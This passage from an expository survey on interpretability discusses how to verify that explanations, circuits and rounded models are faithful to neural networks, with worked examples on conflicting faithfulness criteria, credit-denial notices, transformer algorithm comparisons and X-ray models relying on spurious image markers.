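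The specification can also be incomplete. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues' solver checked that the answer contained every distinct value and that the counts never increased, but not that tied values came in the right order. A program that misordered ties could therefore pass, though the solver still found errors in this case.

A proof of faithfulness has to include both models. Hadad and colleagues do this for circuits in small image classifiers by joining the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification tool then proves that the outputs of the two halves differ by at most a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the given ones.

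Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing sampled images met this stricter requirement of staying within the tolerance throughout the neighborhood, while all the certified circuits did. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while each circuit chosen by sampling took less than a second.

The same construction could in principle join a soft model to its hard version. *SimCert* (2026) describes similar methods that compare a network with its compressed copy by tracking the difference between them from layer to layer. Their bounds are tight because compression changes each weight only slightly, so the bounds would probably be looser for a rounded mixture.

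### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Two sound tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders because they measure different relations between an explanation and a model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations, each of which assigns an importance to every feature, using three published criteria:

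- Infidelity is the average squared error when the importances serve as predictions of these four drops. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
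|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each criterion, as the bold figures show. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so they are a bad choice for someone looking for two features that can support the result by themselves.

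Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without saying what the explanation claims, which depends on how it will be used. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. The notice is accurate about each factor's share of responsibility, but it doesn't help the applicant decide what to fix, because correcting either of the first two factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

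Their analysis covers explanations of single predictions, but a rounded tree or circuit raises the same problem. One has to compare outputs to check that the artifact gives the same answers, and remove a part to check that the part is necessary.

### Same outputs, different computation

All of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyze rely on the model's outputs, and outputs cannot show how a model computes them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting. They then made 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were over 96% accurate.

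Their own test compares internal representations on a scale from 0 to 1. It makes variants of one model by changing parts that don't affect its behavior, then checks whether a second model's representations differ from the first model's more than the variants' do. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, and sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 with counting algorithms. The test doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm, so it might also be useful for comparing a soft model with its hard version. In an ordinary trained network, though, researchers would first have to find out which parts don't affect behavior, and mistakes there would affect the score.

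Intervening on internal values does not always identify a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, which was small enough for them to test every circuit. Many circuits reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The researchers also tested two different algorithms as explanations of the network. For each one, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching value in the network, then compared the results. Both algorithms got perfect scores.

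A faithful artifact can still mislead a reader about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses neural networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on markers labeling the left and right sides of the image. These markers predicted the diagnosis only because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. A perfectly faithful decision tree for such a network would include a test for the markers, even though they have nothing to do with the disease.
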